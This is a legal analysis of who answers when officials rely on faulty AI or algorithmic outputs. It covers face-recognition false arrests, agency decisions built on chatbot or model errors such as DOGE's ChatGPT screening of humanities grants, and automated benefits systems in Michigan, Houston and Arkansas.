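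Two years later, in *Owen v. City of Independence* (1980), the Supreme Court considered whether a city could plead good faith. George Owen, the police chief of Independence, Missouri, had been dismissed without a hearing amid public accusations. The Court did not recognise the right he claimed until after his dismissal, so officials could hardly have known that they were violating it. Five justices nevertheless held that the city had no good-faith immunity. Justice Brennan thought that making cities pay even for honest mistakes would give them a reason to write better rules and supervise their staff, and that taxpayers should bear the cost of a violation instead of the victim. Justice Powell, dissenting, thought it unfair to make cities predict constitutional law.

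Brennan's reasoning suits AI tools, which departments choose, and under it Killinger could lose against the officer and keep his claim against the city. Reno's lawyers may have helped that claim by writing, in Jager's defense, that he followed protocol when he arrested a man he could not identify so that the jail could take fingerprints. That makes Jager look reasonable, but it also suggests that the arrest followed from a city practice. Robison (2026), in *Thousands of unlawful arrests*, reports Killinger's allegation that Reno officers made thousands of arrests in the same way and had neither a policy nor training on face recognition. The number is unproven, but Jager has testified that he made such arrests many times, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

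Most cities do not tell officers to arrest people on a match alone, so plaintiffs usually complain that the city gave no guidance. That claim is much harder to prove than one based on an explicit instruction. Under *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), a failure to train counts as a policy only if it shows deliberate indifference, meaning that the city ignored an obvious risk to people's rights. Plaintiffs normally need a pattern of similar violations to show that. Where police rarely disclose face searches, a person arrested once may have no way to find similar cases.

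Some appeals courts add another obstacle, which limits how much *Owen* helps plaintiffs. In *Szabla v. City of Brooklyn Park* (2007), the Eighth Circuit, which covers North Dakota, held that a city cannot be deliberately indifferent to a right that was not yet clearly established. The Sixth Circuit takes the same view. So if no earlier case had found arrests based on face matches unlawful, that can protect the city from a claim about training, just as it protects the officer. The obstacle would not apply if the city had a written rule that a match is enough for an arrest, because the city would have ordered the violation itself.

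This makes Angela Lipps's claim against Fargo difficult. If the city's leadership did not know about West Fargo's tool, as its chief has said, she will struggle to prove that they ignored a risk. She can reply that the 2017 federal warning about face matches made the need for training obvious. She may have a better chance against the detective. *Kuehl* did not help Woodruff in Michigan, but it is a decision of the Eighth Circuit, which includes North Dakota. Lipps also alleges, as Woodruff did not, that investigators had evidence pointing away from her. The detective will answer that *Kuehl* concerned an arrest without a warrant, whereas a prosecutor and a judge approved the arrest of Lipps.

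Robert Dillon's case in Florida involves more agencies. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named two individuals, the city, and the sheriffs of Jacksonville and Pinellas County in their official capacities, which legally means suing their offices. Pinellas has long run a face-recognition system that other Florida police use. Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* no longer names its sheriff, so a court may never decide what an agency that runs a shared system owes the people the system misidentifies.

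Dillon also wants a permanent injunction, a court order that would change how the police behave. Qualified immunity is no defence to an injunction, but a plaintiff must show that he is personally likely to suffer the same wrong again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court refused an injunction on that ground to a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop. Dillon could argue that if his photo is still in the gallery, any later search for a similar face may return it.

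### Settlements and Detroit's new rules

Most of the money so far has come from settlements. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters, after software falsely matched him to a shoplifter who had stolen watches. His lawyers blamed weak policies, untrained investigators and a suggestive line-up, according to the ACLU of Michigan. The city paid him $300,000 in 2024. Michael Oliver, also from Detroit, and Nijeer Parks, in New Jersey, settled after their lawyers obtained internal records. Randal Quran Reid also settled. Police in Georgia had jailed him for nearly a week over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited.

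A settlement spares a city the risk of losing but sets no precedent, so the next officer can still argue that the law was unclear. Plaintiffs also avoid some risk by settling. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Detroit offered Woodruff a settlement before Levy ruled, but the two sides did not agree and she lost. Michael Oliver had earlier risked being barred from contesting probable cause, because Detroit's lawyers argued that a state court had already decided the question in his criminal case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*.

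Officers rarely pay damages themselves. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that governments had paid about 99.98 per cent of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights suits against police. Qualified immunity therefore mostly protects public budgets and spares officers the strain of a lawsuit. If the main worry is that an honest detective could lose his house over a false AI match, indemnification already covers it.

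Williams's settlement imposed rules on Detroit police, which a damages award would not have done. Police may not arrest anyone on a face match, or on a match followed by a line-up, without independent and reliable evidence. The agreement also requires training and an audit of earlier cases in which police used face recognition to obtain arrest warrants, and a federal court can enforce it for four years. The city had begun to change its rules in 2023, after Woodruff sued. At the time, the department defended the software and blamed a detective and the line-up, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*.

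Those rules would probably have prevented Woodruff's arrest, since the police had little against her except a match and a line-up. But they bind only Detroit, and when the ACLU wrote its brief in December 2024, it knew of no other department with equally strong protections. A person whose arrest broke the rules would still have to prove a constitutional violation to win damages.

### Federal agents

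A person misidentified by a federal agent has even fewer options, because § 1983 covers only people acting under state or local authority. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue federal narcotics agents directly under the Fourth Amendment for searching his home and arresting him without a warrant. The Court has not extended that right to a new kind of case since 1980.

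*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) made an extension of *Bivens* very unlikely. Robert Boule owned an inn beside the Canadian border in Washington State. He said that Erik Egbert, a Border Patrol agent, shoved him to the ground while checking on a Turkish guest, then prompted a tax audit of him after he complained. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that courts should refuse a claim if there is any reason to think that Congress is better placed to create it. He found two such reasons: the case involved border security, and Boule could complain to the Border Patrol itself, although he had no right to take part in its investigation or appeal the result. Justice Sotomayor thought Boule's excessive force claim was hardly different from the one in *Bivens*. The Court did not reach qualified immunity, because that defense matters only if the plaintiff has a right to sue.

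Immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces in the street and search government databases for a match. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the news site 404 Media that officials at Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated a match as "definitive". He said they had told the committee that an officer could disregard a birth certificate if the app identified someone as a foreigner. A policy like that would be strong evidence against a city under *Monell*, but nobody can bring a *Monell* claim against a federal agency. A citizen whom agents held for a day because of a false match would probably also lose a damages suit against the agents under *Egbert*, since a court would likely see immigration enforcement as a matter for Congress.

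She could sue the United States itself under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people recover for some wrongs by federal employees, including false arrest, under the law of the state where the wrong happened. She must first file a claim with the agency, and a judge decides the case without a jury. The government can also argue that the Act exempts decisions involving discretion. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court revived a suit over an FBI raid on the wrong house in Atlanta, which the lead agent blamed on his GPS device. But the Court held that this exemption can apply even to claims like false arrest, and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether it did. A decision about how thoroughly to verify a face match could raise the same dispute.

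Illinois passed a law in December 2025 that lets people sue immigration agents for violating the Constitution, and the federal government challenged it in court within weeks. Others are trying the Privacy Act, which regulates federal records about individuals. EPIC (2026) has published a July complaint that uses the Act to challenge face recognition in Homeland Security's Automated Targeting System. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and it allows damages only for intentional or wilful violations, so an agency that made an honest mistake owes none.

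## Does an agency decision stand if it rests on an AI error?

An agency decision that rests on an AI error often does not stand, and the official's good faith does not protect it, because a court can set it aside without finding anyone at fault. Deterrence and fair warning, which were central to the criminal and damages cases, therefore matter little here.

Reasonable reliance still matters indirectly, because courts let agencies rely on models and outside experts, within limits. Courts also seldom ask how an official actually reached a decision. A decision based on an AI error can therefore stand because nobody outside the agency learns of the error.

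### Reasons that connect the facts to the decision

In 1977 the federal government ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically, a rule it expected to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cancelled the rule in 1981, under a new president. Carmakers planned to use automatic belts in nearly all their cars, and the agency thought many people would detach them and leave them off.

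In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously held the cancellation unlawful. Even if the agency was right about the belts, it should have considered requiring airbags alone, and it never did. Five justices also thought the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly.

Justice White's opinion in *State Farm* is still the standard account of arbitrary-and-capricious review. A decision fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. The agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It must also give its reasons when it makes the decision, because a court will not accept reasons its lawyers supply later.

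An AI error will most often lead an agency to give an explanation that contradicts the evidence. In June 2025 ProPublica reported on a program that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used to identify Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The program gave a language model only the opening pages of each contract, and the model valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, though some were worth about $35,000. The engineer who wrote the program said nobody should simply act on its results. Disputes over cancelled contracts go to other courts under other rules, but an agency that refused a licence because of a similar mistake would find it very hard to defend the refusal, because the correct figure would be in its own files.

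### Models and outside experts

Long before chatbots, agencies relied on computer models to predict how smoke spreads or what a fuel rule will cost. Judges cannot rerun the calculations, and they generally accept a reasonable model even if a better one exists. But the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, expects an agency to explain its model's assumptions and defend them when someone disputes them.

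That court found a model unreasonable in *Columbia Falls Aluminum Co. v. EPA* (1998). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set standards for treated waste from aluminium smelters using a laboratory test that imitates conditions in an ordinary landfill. The waste went to a different kind of landfill, where more arsenic and fluoride leached out than the test had predicted. The agency knew this but kept using the test. The court struck down the treatment standard because a model must bear some rational relationship to the reality it represents. A department is in a similar position if it keeps using a fraud score after its own staff have found that most of the flags are wrong.

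In *City of Tacoma v. FERC* (2006), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a license that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had granted to a hydroelectric project in Washington State after consulting federal wildlife agencies about threatened species. The court said that an agency must not "blindly adopt" the conclusions of the experts it consults, because the agency itself is responsible for obeying the law. But the agency does not have to redo their work. The court asks whether relying on the experts was arbitrary, not whether the experts were right. A challenger usually has to point to information that the experts overlooked or a flaw that is plain from their report. The city had neither, so the court upheld the commission's reliance on the wildlife agencies.

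This comes close to the objectively reasonable reliance that protects police. An agency that used a well-tested model and had no sign of a problem might keep its decision even though the output was wrong. But courts should be more cautious about AI, because people can challenge the opinions of government wildlife biologists in court and cannot bring that kind of case against a vendor's model. If judges look only at whether the agency's reliance was reasonable, no court may ever examine the model.

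The Fourth Circuit enforced the limit in *Ergon-West Virginia v. EPA* (2018). Federal law requires refiners to blend biofuel into petrol and diesel or buy credits instead, but small refineries can ask the EPA for an exemption if the cost is a disproportionate hardship. The Department of Energy, which uses a scoring system to advise on these requests, recommended against exempting a refinery in Newell, West Virginia, and the EPA followed the recommendation. The court set the denial aside because the EPA had not addressed the refinery's evidence undercutting the department's analysis.

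In these cases, an expert body's score is the closest thing to an AI output. *Ergon* suggests that a person who receives a bad score should give the agency the contrary evidence before it decides, which she can do only if she knows the score exists. If the agency then repeats the score without answering her, she has a good argument on appeal.

### Models that give no usable reasons

No court has required an agency to explain every step inside a model. Even if nobody can interpret a model, an agency could still say what the model predicts, how it performed on similar cases, and what staff did when other evidence conflicted with its prediction.

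Suppose that software marks 1,000 licence applications as incomplete, and the agency rejects them all. Staff then check 100 of the rejected applications at random and find that 20 were complete. (The figures are invented.) The agency should expect this many wrongful rejections:

1,000 × 20/100 = 200

The agency could not reasonably let the other 900 rejections stand without reading them. An agency that never ran the check is hardly better off, because it can't say why a flag from the software is a reason to reject anybody.

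Suppose instead that the check finds only one complete application in 100, so that about 10 of the 1,000 applicants were wrongly rejected. The agency can probably defend the system as a whole, but not the rejection of an applicant whose complete file it had. Administrative law is stricter here than the Fourth Amendment, under which police can lawfully arrest an innocent person. An agency that calls an application incomplete is making a factual claim that its own file can disprove.

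A language model raises a different problem because it will supply reasons on request, and those reasons may have little to do with what produced its answer. Once an official signs the text, the law treats the reasons as the agency's own, and a court judges them like any others. A competent draft will mention every factor the statute lists. Arbitrary-and-capricious review has worked partly because staff had to look at the evidence before they could write good reasons, and a drafting tool can remove that need. Judges who want to know whether anyone looked at the evidence will probably have to pay more attention to whether the decision letter deals with the specifics of the case, such as what the applicant actually wrote.

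Two of the usual grounds for deference are also weaker. Courts defer to agencies on technical matters because agency staff know the subject, but a general-purpose chatbot's answer doesn't come from their knowledge. Courts have owed agencies no binding deference on the meaning of a statute since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so they owe none to an AI output that misreads the law.

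### Errors that do not undo the decision

A proven AI error is not always enough to overturn an agency decision, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to consider whether the error caused harm. When an agency refuses a permit for two separate reasons and a wrong AI output affected only one, the refusal will stand if the agency would clearly have refused on the other ground alone.

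A court may also send a decision back to the agency without cancelling it. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the D.C. Circuit weighed how serious the agency's error was against the disruption that cancelling its rule would cause, and left a badly explained fee rule in force while the commission tried again. That compromise suits a fee schedule, but a family whose payments stopped because of a false flag would go without money while the agency improved its explanation.

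A court can also set aside an agency's second attempt. After the Fourth Circuit's 2018 ruling, the EPA turned down the West Virginia refinery again, and in 2020 the court set aside that denial too.

### Why courts rarely ask how an official decided

In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, set maximum fees for the firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms said he had not considered the evidence himself. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court agreed that this would be unlawful if true. It held that "the one who decides must hear," though subordinates may sift and summarise the evidence.

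Wallace then had to testify. He had dipped into the bulky record "to get its drift," read the firms' briefs, and signed findings that his department's staff had drafted, with some changes to the rates. In 1938 the Court threw out his order because the firms had never had a fair chance to see and answer the government's case. But it added that if he had given them a proper hearing, it would not be the courts' role to probe his mental processes. When the dispute returned in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that Wallace should never have been questioned this way, any more than a judge should be.

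So the *Morgan* cases impose a duty but also set a rule that makes it hard to enforce. An official who signs an AI draft after skimming it may be doing much what Wallace did, and may not be deciding at all, but the person affected normally cannot question him under oath to find out. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), about a motorway through a Memphis park, lets judges question officials if the agency made no findings at the time, or if there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

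The rule against questioning officials about their reasoning is easier to justify for their own thinking than for their use of software. Officials would be less frank, and would lose a great deal of time, if anyone unhappy with a decision could cross-examine them. Handing over a saved prompt and its answer is far less of a burden. The government would reply that prompts and answers are internal deliberations. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) the D.C. Circuit held that deliberative documents ordinarily stay out of the administrative record, the file on which a court reviews a decision. Courts have not settled whether a question typed to a chatbot counts as deliberation. I think an output the agency acted on is evidence, like a laboratory result, and belongs in the record.

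### The presumption of regularity since 2025

The other obstacle is the presumption of regularity, under which courts assume that officials did their duty unless clear evidence shows otherwise. A judge will therefore assume that a caseworker who signed a denial had read the file, and that the record the agency produced is complete. The usual citation is *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), in which the Supreme Court refused to undo the wartime sale of seized German patents.

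The presumption can fail. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said he had added a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce voting rights law. Internal documents showed that he had decided much earlier and had gone looking for a department to make the request. Chief Justice Roberts called the explanation contrived and sent the decision back.

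Judges have doubted the government more openly since 2025. By that autumn the legal site Just Security had collected dozens of cases in which judges found that the Trump administration had disobeyed orders, given unreliable information or acted without adequate reasons. In August 2025 Judge Paul Friedman of the federal trial court in Washington wrote, in a case about the union rights of teachers in military schools, that the president might have forfeited the presumption of regularity. In January 2026 the chief federal judge in Minnesota, Patrick Schiltz, listed 96 court orders that he said immigration authorities had violated. Appeals judges have been slower to abandon deference. In May and June 2025 the D.C. Circuit put on hold two of Friedman's earlier orders in similar union cases.

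These doubts concern honesty and obedience, so they probably do little to help someone whose caseworker trusted a wrong score. The caseworker did not lie, so there is no sign of bad faith to justify opening the file. Unless a rule requires agencies to disclose their use of AI, the presumption protects careless reliance better than it protects deceit.

### The cancelled humanities grants

A lawsuit over National Endowment for the Humanities grants shows how hard it can be to uncover an agency's use of AI. In April 2025 the endowment cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars, museums and other organisations. The cancellation letters said it was redirecting its money to suit the president's agenda, and did not mention software.

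The Authors Guild, the American Historical Association and others sued, arguing that the government had punished viewpoints it disliked. Because such a claim depends on motive, they were able to question officials and obtain internal records, which people challenging an agency decision usually can't do. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) describes what that evidence showed about the role of DOGE staff. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that the staff used ChatGPT and lists of keywords connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) to choose grants to terminate.

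The prompt required a yes or no on whether each project related "at all" to DEI, with an explanation of under 120 characters. It did not define DEI. ChatGPT linked one of the projects, a replacement heating and cooling system for a museum, to DEI.

On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon, in Manhattan, ruled that the humanities grant cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to end the funding, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026). She found that the government had chosen which grants to cancel based on the viewpoints they expressed, and had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics in doing so.

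The ruling did not depend on ChatGPT's mistakes, such as the one about the museum's heating system. If the model had sorted every project correctly, the government would still have discriminated, because officials chose the question and their trust in the answers could not make it lawful. The finding about DOGE's authority applies more widely. It resembles the first *Morgan* case, because Congress gave the power over these grants to particular officials and other people exercised it. A similar objection applies to an agency head who signs whatever a model recommends without considering it, though it is harder to make because the person who signed had the power to decide.

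Grant recipients who want to argue that a chatbot's one-line answer is no reason to cancel a grant now face a problem of jurisdiction. In June 2025 a judge in Boston called the directives behind the cancellation of research grants at the National Institutes of Health "arbitrary and capricious" and ordered the government to restore some of the funding, as Waldman (2025) reported in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*. Two months later the Supreme Court voted five to four to pause the order to restore the money. The majority thought that such claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly hears disputes over money the government owes. A different majority left the ruling against the directives in place.

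McMahon explained that her court could still hear the humanities case because it involved more than a breach of contract and because an emergency order from the Supreme Court had not displaced settled rules on jurisdiction, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Someone who loses a grant because of an honest AI error and has no constitutional claim may be limited to seeking money in the Court of Federal Claims.

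### Scores that nobody could check

Teachers in Houston had the opposite problem. They knew their school district rated them with an algorithm but could not find out how it worked. The district used the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. It estimated how much a teacher's pupils had improved on standardised tests compared with pupils across Texas. The district could dismiss teachers for low scores. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets. The district did not verify or audit the scores, and it conceded that teachers could not replicate them, according to a summary on the legal research site Midpage.

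The teachers' union sued under § 1983, relying on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to take away a protected job without fair procedures. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith (2017) thought a jury could find that the district had broken that rule. A teacher is entitled to enough information to contest the reason for her dismissal, and Smith called the scores a "mysterious 'black box'". They could be wrong because of anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code. The district had told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change other teachers' scores.

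Smith rejected the teachers' other main argument, that judging them by these scores was irrational. The constitutional test for that is very lenient, and the model measured something connected with teaching, so the district was entitled to believe in it. The secrecy put the dismissals in doubt, and the district's sincerity did not remove that doubt. The teachers did not have to prove that any score was wrong, which would have been impossible without the secret material. That makes the secrecy claim more useful than arbitrary-and-capricious review to people who suspect an error they can't see, although only those with a protected interest, such as a permanent job or a benefit that the law entitles them to, can bring it.

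A New York court had used ordinary administrative review against a similar model a year earlier, in *Lederman v. King* (2016). The growth score of Sheri Lederman, a primary school teacher on Long Island, had dropped from 14 out of 20 to 1 in a single year, although her pupils had done about as well as before. The judge set the rating aside as arbitrary and capricious, partly because the state could not explain the drop. Lederman could prove her case without seeing inside the model because she had two scores that made no sense together. Someone with only one score would have less evidence.

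Smith wrote that the proper remedy would be to overturn the policy and leave SAS's trade secrets alone, so he did not order the company to reveal its code. A public body that wants to dismiss people by algorithm therefore has to find one that those people can check. His ruling let the suit continue towards a trial, but the district settled that October. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* reports that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not independently verify. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national parent, said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

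## Do officials answer personally for automated benefits errors?

Officials have rarely paid with their own money when software wrongly accused people of fraud or cut their benefits. In Michigan and Arkansas, people sued the officials personally, but the state paid. Federal employees who approve payments face a stricter rule and may have to repay a mistaken payment themselves. One way to avoid that is to show that reasonable diligence would not have revealed the mistake.

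### How Michigan's software found fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began checking claims with new software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). It compared benefit records from the previous six years with the wages that employers had reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but the agency paid benefits by the week, so the software spread each quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. A dissenting appeals judge, whose opinion appears in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, gives the example of a woman who draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March:

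$1,300 / 13 weeks = $100 a week

The software would treat her as having earned $100 each week of January, while she was telling the agency she had no income.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It asked why the person had believed they were entitled to benefits and offered eight answers. The system automatically issued a finding of fraud if the person chose "I needed the money", said that somebody else had filed the claim or reported for them, or failed to reply within ten days. Most of the fraud findings came from people who missed that deadline. Four other answers led to a finding of mistaken overpayment, and only "Other" took a case out of the automatic process.

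The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest of 1 per cent a month. Someone who had received $400 could owe $3,232 four years later. Many people had stopped claiming long before and had since moved, but the agency wrote to their old addresses. State auditors found that staff had left more than 90 per cent of calls to the number in the letters unanswered. One woman discovered her debt on a credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy. Penalties and interest increased a state fund from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

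The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. That November the U.S. Department of Labor reported that the agency's practices had violated federal law, partly because it did not state in the questionnaires what it suspected.

### What the 93 per cent figure measures

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93 per cent of the time, comes from a state review of 22,427 of the roughly 53,600 automatic fraud findings. Staff upheld 1,462 and overturned 20,965 (Associated Press, 2017). Federal judges later attributed the figure to Michigan's auditor general, but according to the Associated Press, the auditor found that only 8 per cent of computer-made findings survived appeal.

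In August 2017, the agency published a fuller review of 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. The figures below come from *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), a statement by the Talent Investment Agency, the unemployment agency's parent department.

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
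|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these make about 44,100 reversals, or 70 per cent. Cases that an investigator had handled were wrong less often, but still nearly half the time. The comparison does not show how much the investigators helped, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random.

Some people still owed money after a reversal. According to the department, most people whose cases were reversed had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Others had not earned the wages in the weeks when they claimed benefits. The fourfold penalty depended on intent, which the software could not determine from a discrepancy between two records.

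### Why the officials could not blame the software

Patti Cahoo and four other people sued several agency officials and contractors in 2017. Section 1983 allows damages against a city but not against a state agency, so the plaintiffs had to sue the officials as individuals. The officials claimed qualified immunity, arguing that no court had held that officials violate the Constitution by continuing to use a computer system after reports that it performs badly.

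In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), three Sixth Circuit judges refused to dismiss the main claim. Like Houston's teachers, the plaintiffs relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, or fair procedures. In 1969 the Supreme Court had required a hearing before a creditor could have a worker's wages withheld, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) it had required one before officials stopped welfare payments. Judge Eric Clay wrote that every reasonable employee should therefore have known that people were entitled to notice and a hearing before losing benefits, wages or tax refunds.

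The officials also argued that the software had caused the losses. Clay answered that "MiDAS did not create itself", and that the officials had put the system in place, run it and enforced its findings. He thought requiring an earlier case about similar software would let officials escape liability just by adopting new technology.

This claim could succeed where Porcha Woodruff's failed because the duty to give a hearing depends on what the state takes, not on how it decides to take it. An official can know, without judging the software, that a person must be told of the accusation and given a chance to answer it before losing her wages. Whether police have probable cause, by contrast, depends on how much a face match proves, which courts had hardly considered.

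The software's accuracy still affects how much process is due. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. In Cahoo's case, the judges had to accept the alleged error rate of 93 per cent, and it weighed heavily against the agency. But they warned her that she would later need evidence of what each official had done.

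### Why the last two officials won in 2023

In August 2020, before the lawsuit reached a jury, the trial judge, David Lawson, dismissed SAS, the company that also supplied Houston's teacher scores, from the case. He found that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue SAS because they could not trace their injuries to its conduct. SAS had sold Michigan a separate program that suggested which claims to investigate. According to the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the program started in June 2015, after the agency had made its findings against all five plaintiffs.

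Lawson also refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone the agency had accused. He wanted a jury to hear the claims against the agency's former director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, and an adviser, Stephen Geskey. In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit overruled him by two votes to one and granted both officials qualified immunity.

The majority stood by the 2019 ruling but said the evidence now showed a different case. The agency had not stopped any current payments to the four remaining plaintiffs. It had sent each of them a questionnaire and notices of the fraud finding, which gave them 30 days to object, and it took money only months or years later. Old Supreme Court cases plainly forbade taking the money without any notice or hearing, but no earlier case had established that notices like these, followed by several levels of appeal, were inadequate. The majority said it would have ruled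 the same way if employees had done all the work, because "Technology has nothing to do with it".

The dissenting judge thought the agency had deprived people of their property as soon as it declared them guilty and imposed the debt. On that view, the appeals came too late to count, and the only chance to respond beforehand was the questionnaire that did not mention fraud. She also thought a jury could find that Moffett-Massey had known what was wrong. Moffett-Massey had disregarded internal warnings and rejected Geskey's advice to abolish the automatic rules. People who appealed had trouble learning the basis for the software's finding. When some administrative judges objected to receiving the agency's reasons privately, the agency stopped giving them fraud cases.

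The majority agreed that it made no sense to let software decide what a claimant intended, but it did not treat the policy as clearly unlawful just because it was bad. That is a fair reading of qualified immunity, though it weakens the 2019 ruling. Officials can be liable for sending no notice, but they will probably be immune for sending a confusing one to an old address until a court has held similar conduct unlawful.

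Moffett-Massey did face a consequence at work. In January 2017, about three weeks after news reports of the 93 per cent error rate, her superior moved her to "special projects". The next month the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a separate federal lawsuit by agreeing to make its new practices binding, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

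### Making the state pay

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He objected online in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June while his case was still unresolved. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits all along and returned the money. He and others sued the agency, rather than individual officials, in state court under Michigan's constitution.

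The Michigan Supreme Court ruled for the plaintiffs by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The decision allows people to recover damages from the state for violations of the state constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. The state is also liable for what its employees do when they are not following a policy, unlike a city under the *Monell* rule. The three dissenters would not have allowed damages, and two of them argued that only the legislature may create such a claim.

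Because the state itself was the defendant, the plaintiffs did not have to show that a particular official should have known better. Three months later Michigan agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

About 3,200 people shared the settlement (Bridge Michigan, 2024), an average of $6,250 each before lawyers' fees. Their lawyer said everyone would get back more than they had lost. The agency had wrongly accused roughly 40,000 people, but the class included only those who had paid, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to defend themselves (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). The agency had separately promised refunds of more than $20.8 million after its 2017 review.

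### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people at home with washing, meals and laundry, so that they can stay out of institutions. A state nurse used to decide how many hours of care each person needed. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began calculating the hours with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, and almost half the people in the programme lost hours. In a later suit, people with severe physical disabilities alleged that their hours had been cut by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

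The Arkansas Department of Human Services could say that it had done what others expected. According to its *Court Ordered Information*, federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. Two judges still ruled against the department, and neither had to find that the algorithm had miscalculated anyone's hours. In November 2016 a federal judge ordered the department to explain each cut in plain terms. In May 2018 a state judge barred it from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted the rule, because it had not given the public adequate notice, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

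The department introduced a different assessment in January 2019, which also used an algorithm. Afterwards Ginger Elder lost all her care, and Jacquelyn Dearmore and Benjamin Taylor lost some of theirs. All three appealed and asked to keep their hours until a hearing, as the Medicaid rules allow, but the department cut the hours anyway. It said it had done so by mistake. The three went without services for two or three months and sued the director, Cindy Gillespie, and other officials.

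In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the Eighth Circuit unanimously refused to dismiss the claims. Courts had already told officials that people losing benefits are entitled to adequate notice, and the 2016 order in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* had concerned the same programme. The judges also accepted that a supervisor can be liable for creating or applying an unlawful policy, even without handling individual cases. As in the first *Cahoo* appeal, they assumed the allegations were true, and they left the officials free to raise immunity again once there was evidence.

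No court had to decide that question, because the parties settled in 2023. The state paid $460,000, with $120,000 going to each plaintiff and $100,000 to their lawyers (Albarado, *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement, program improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials*, 2023). The lawyers credit the immunity ruling for the settlement. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three Disabled Arkansans Obtain Historic Settlement and Program Improvements* (2023), the lawyers had told the department at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019 that it was failing to continue benefits during appeals. Those warnings would have helped the plaintiffs at a trial, because they made an innocent mistake harder to believe. Under the settlement, benefits now continue during a timely appeal unless the person opts out (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023).

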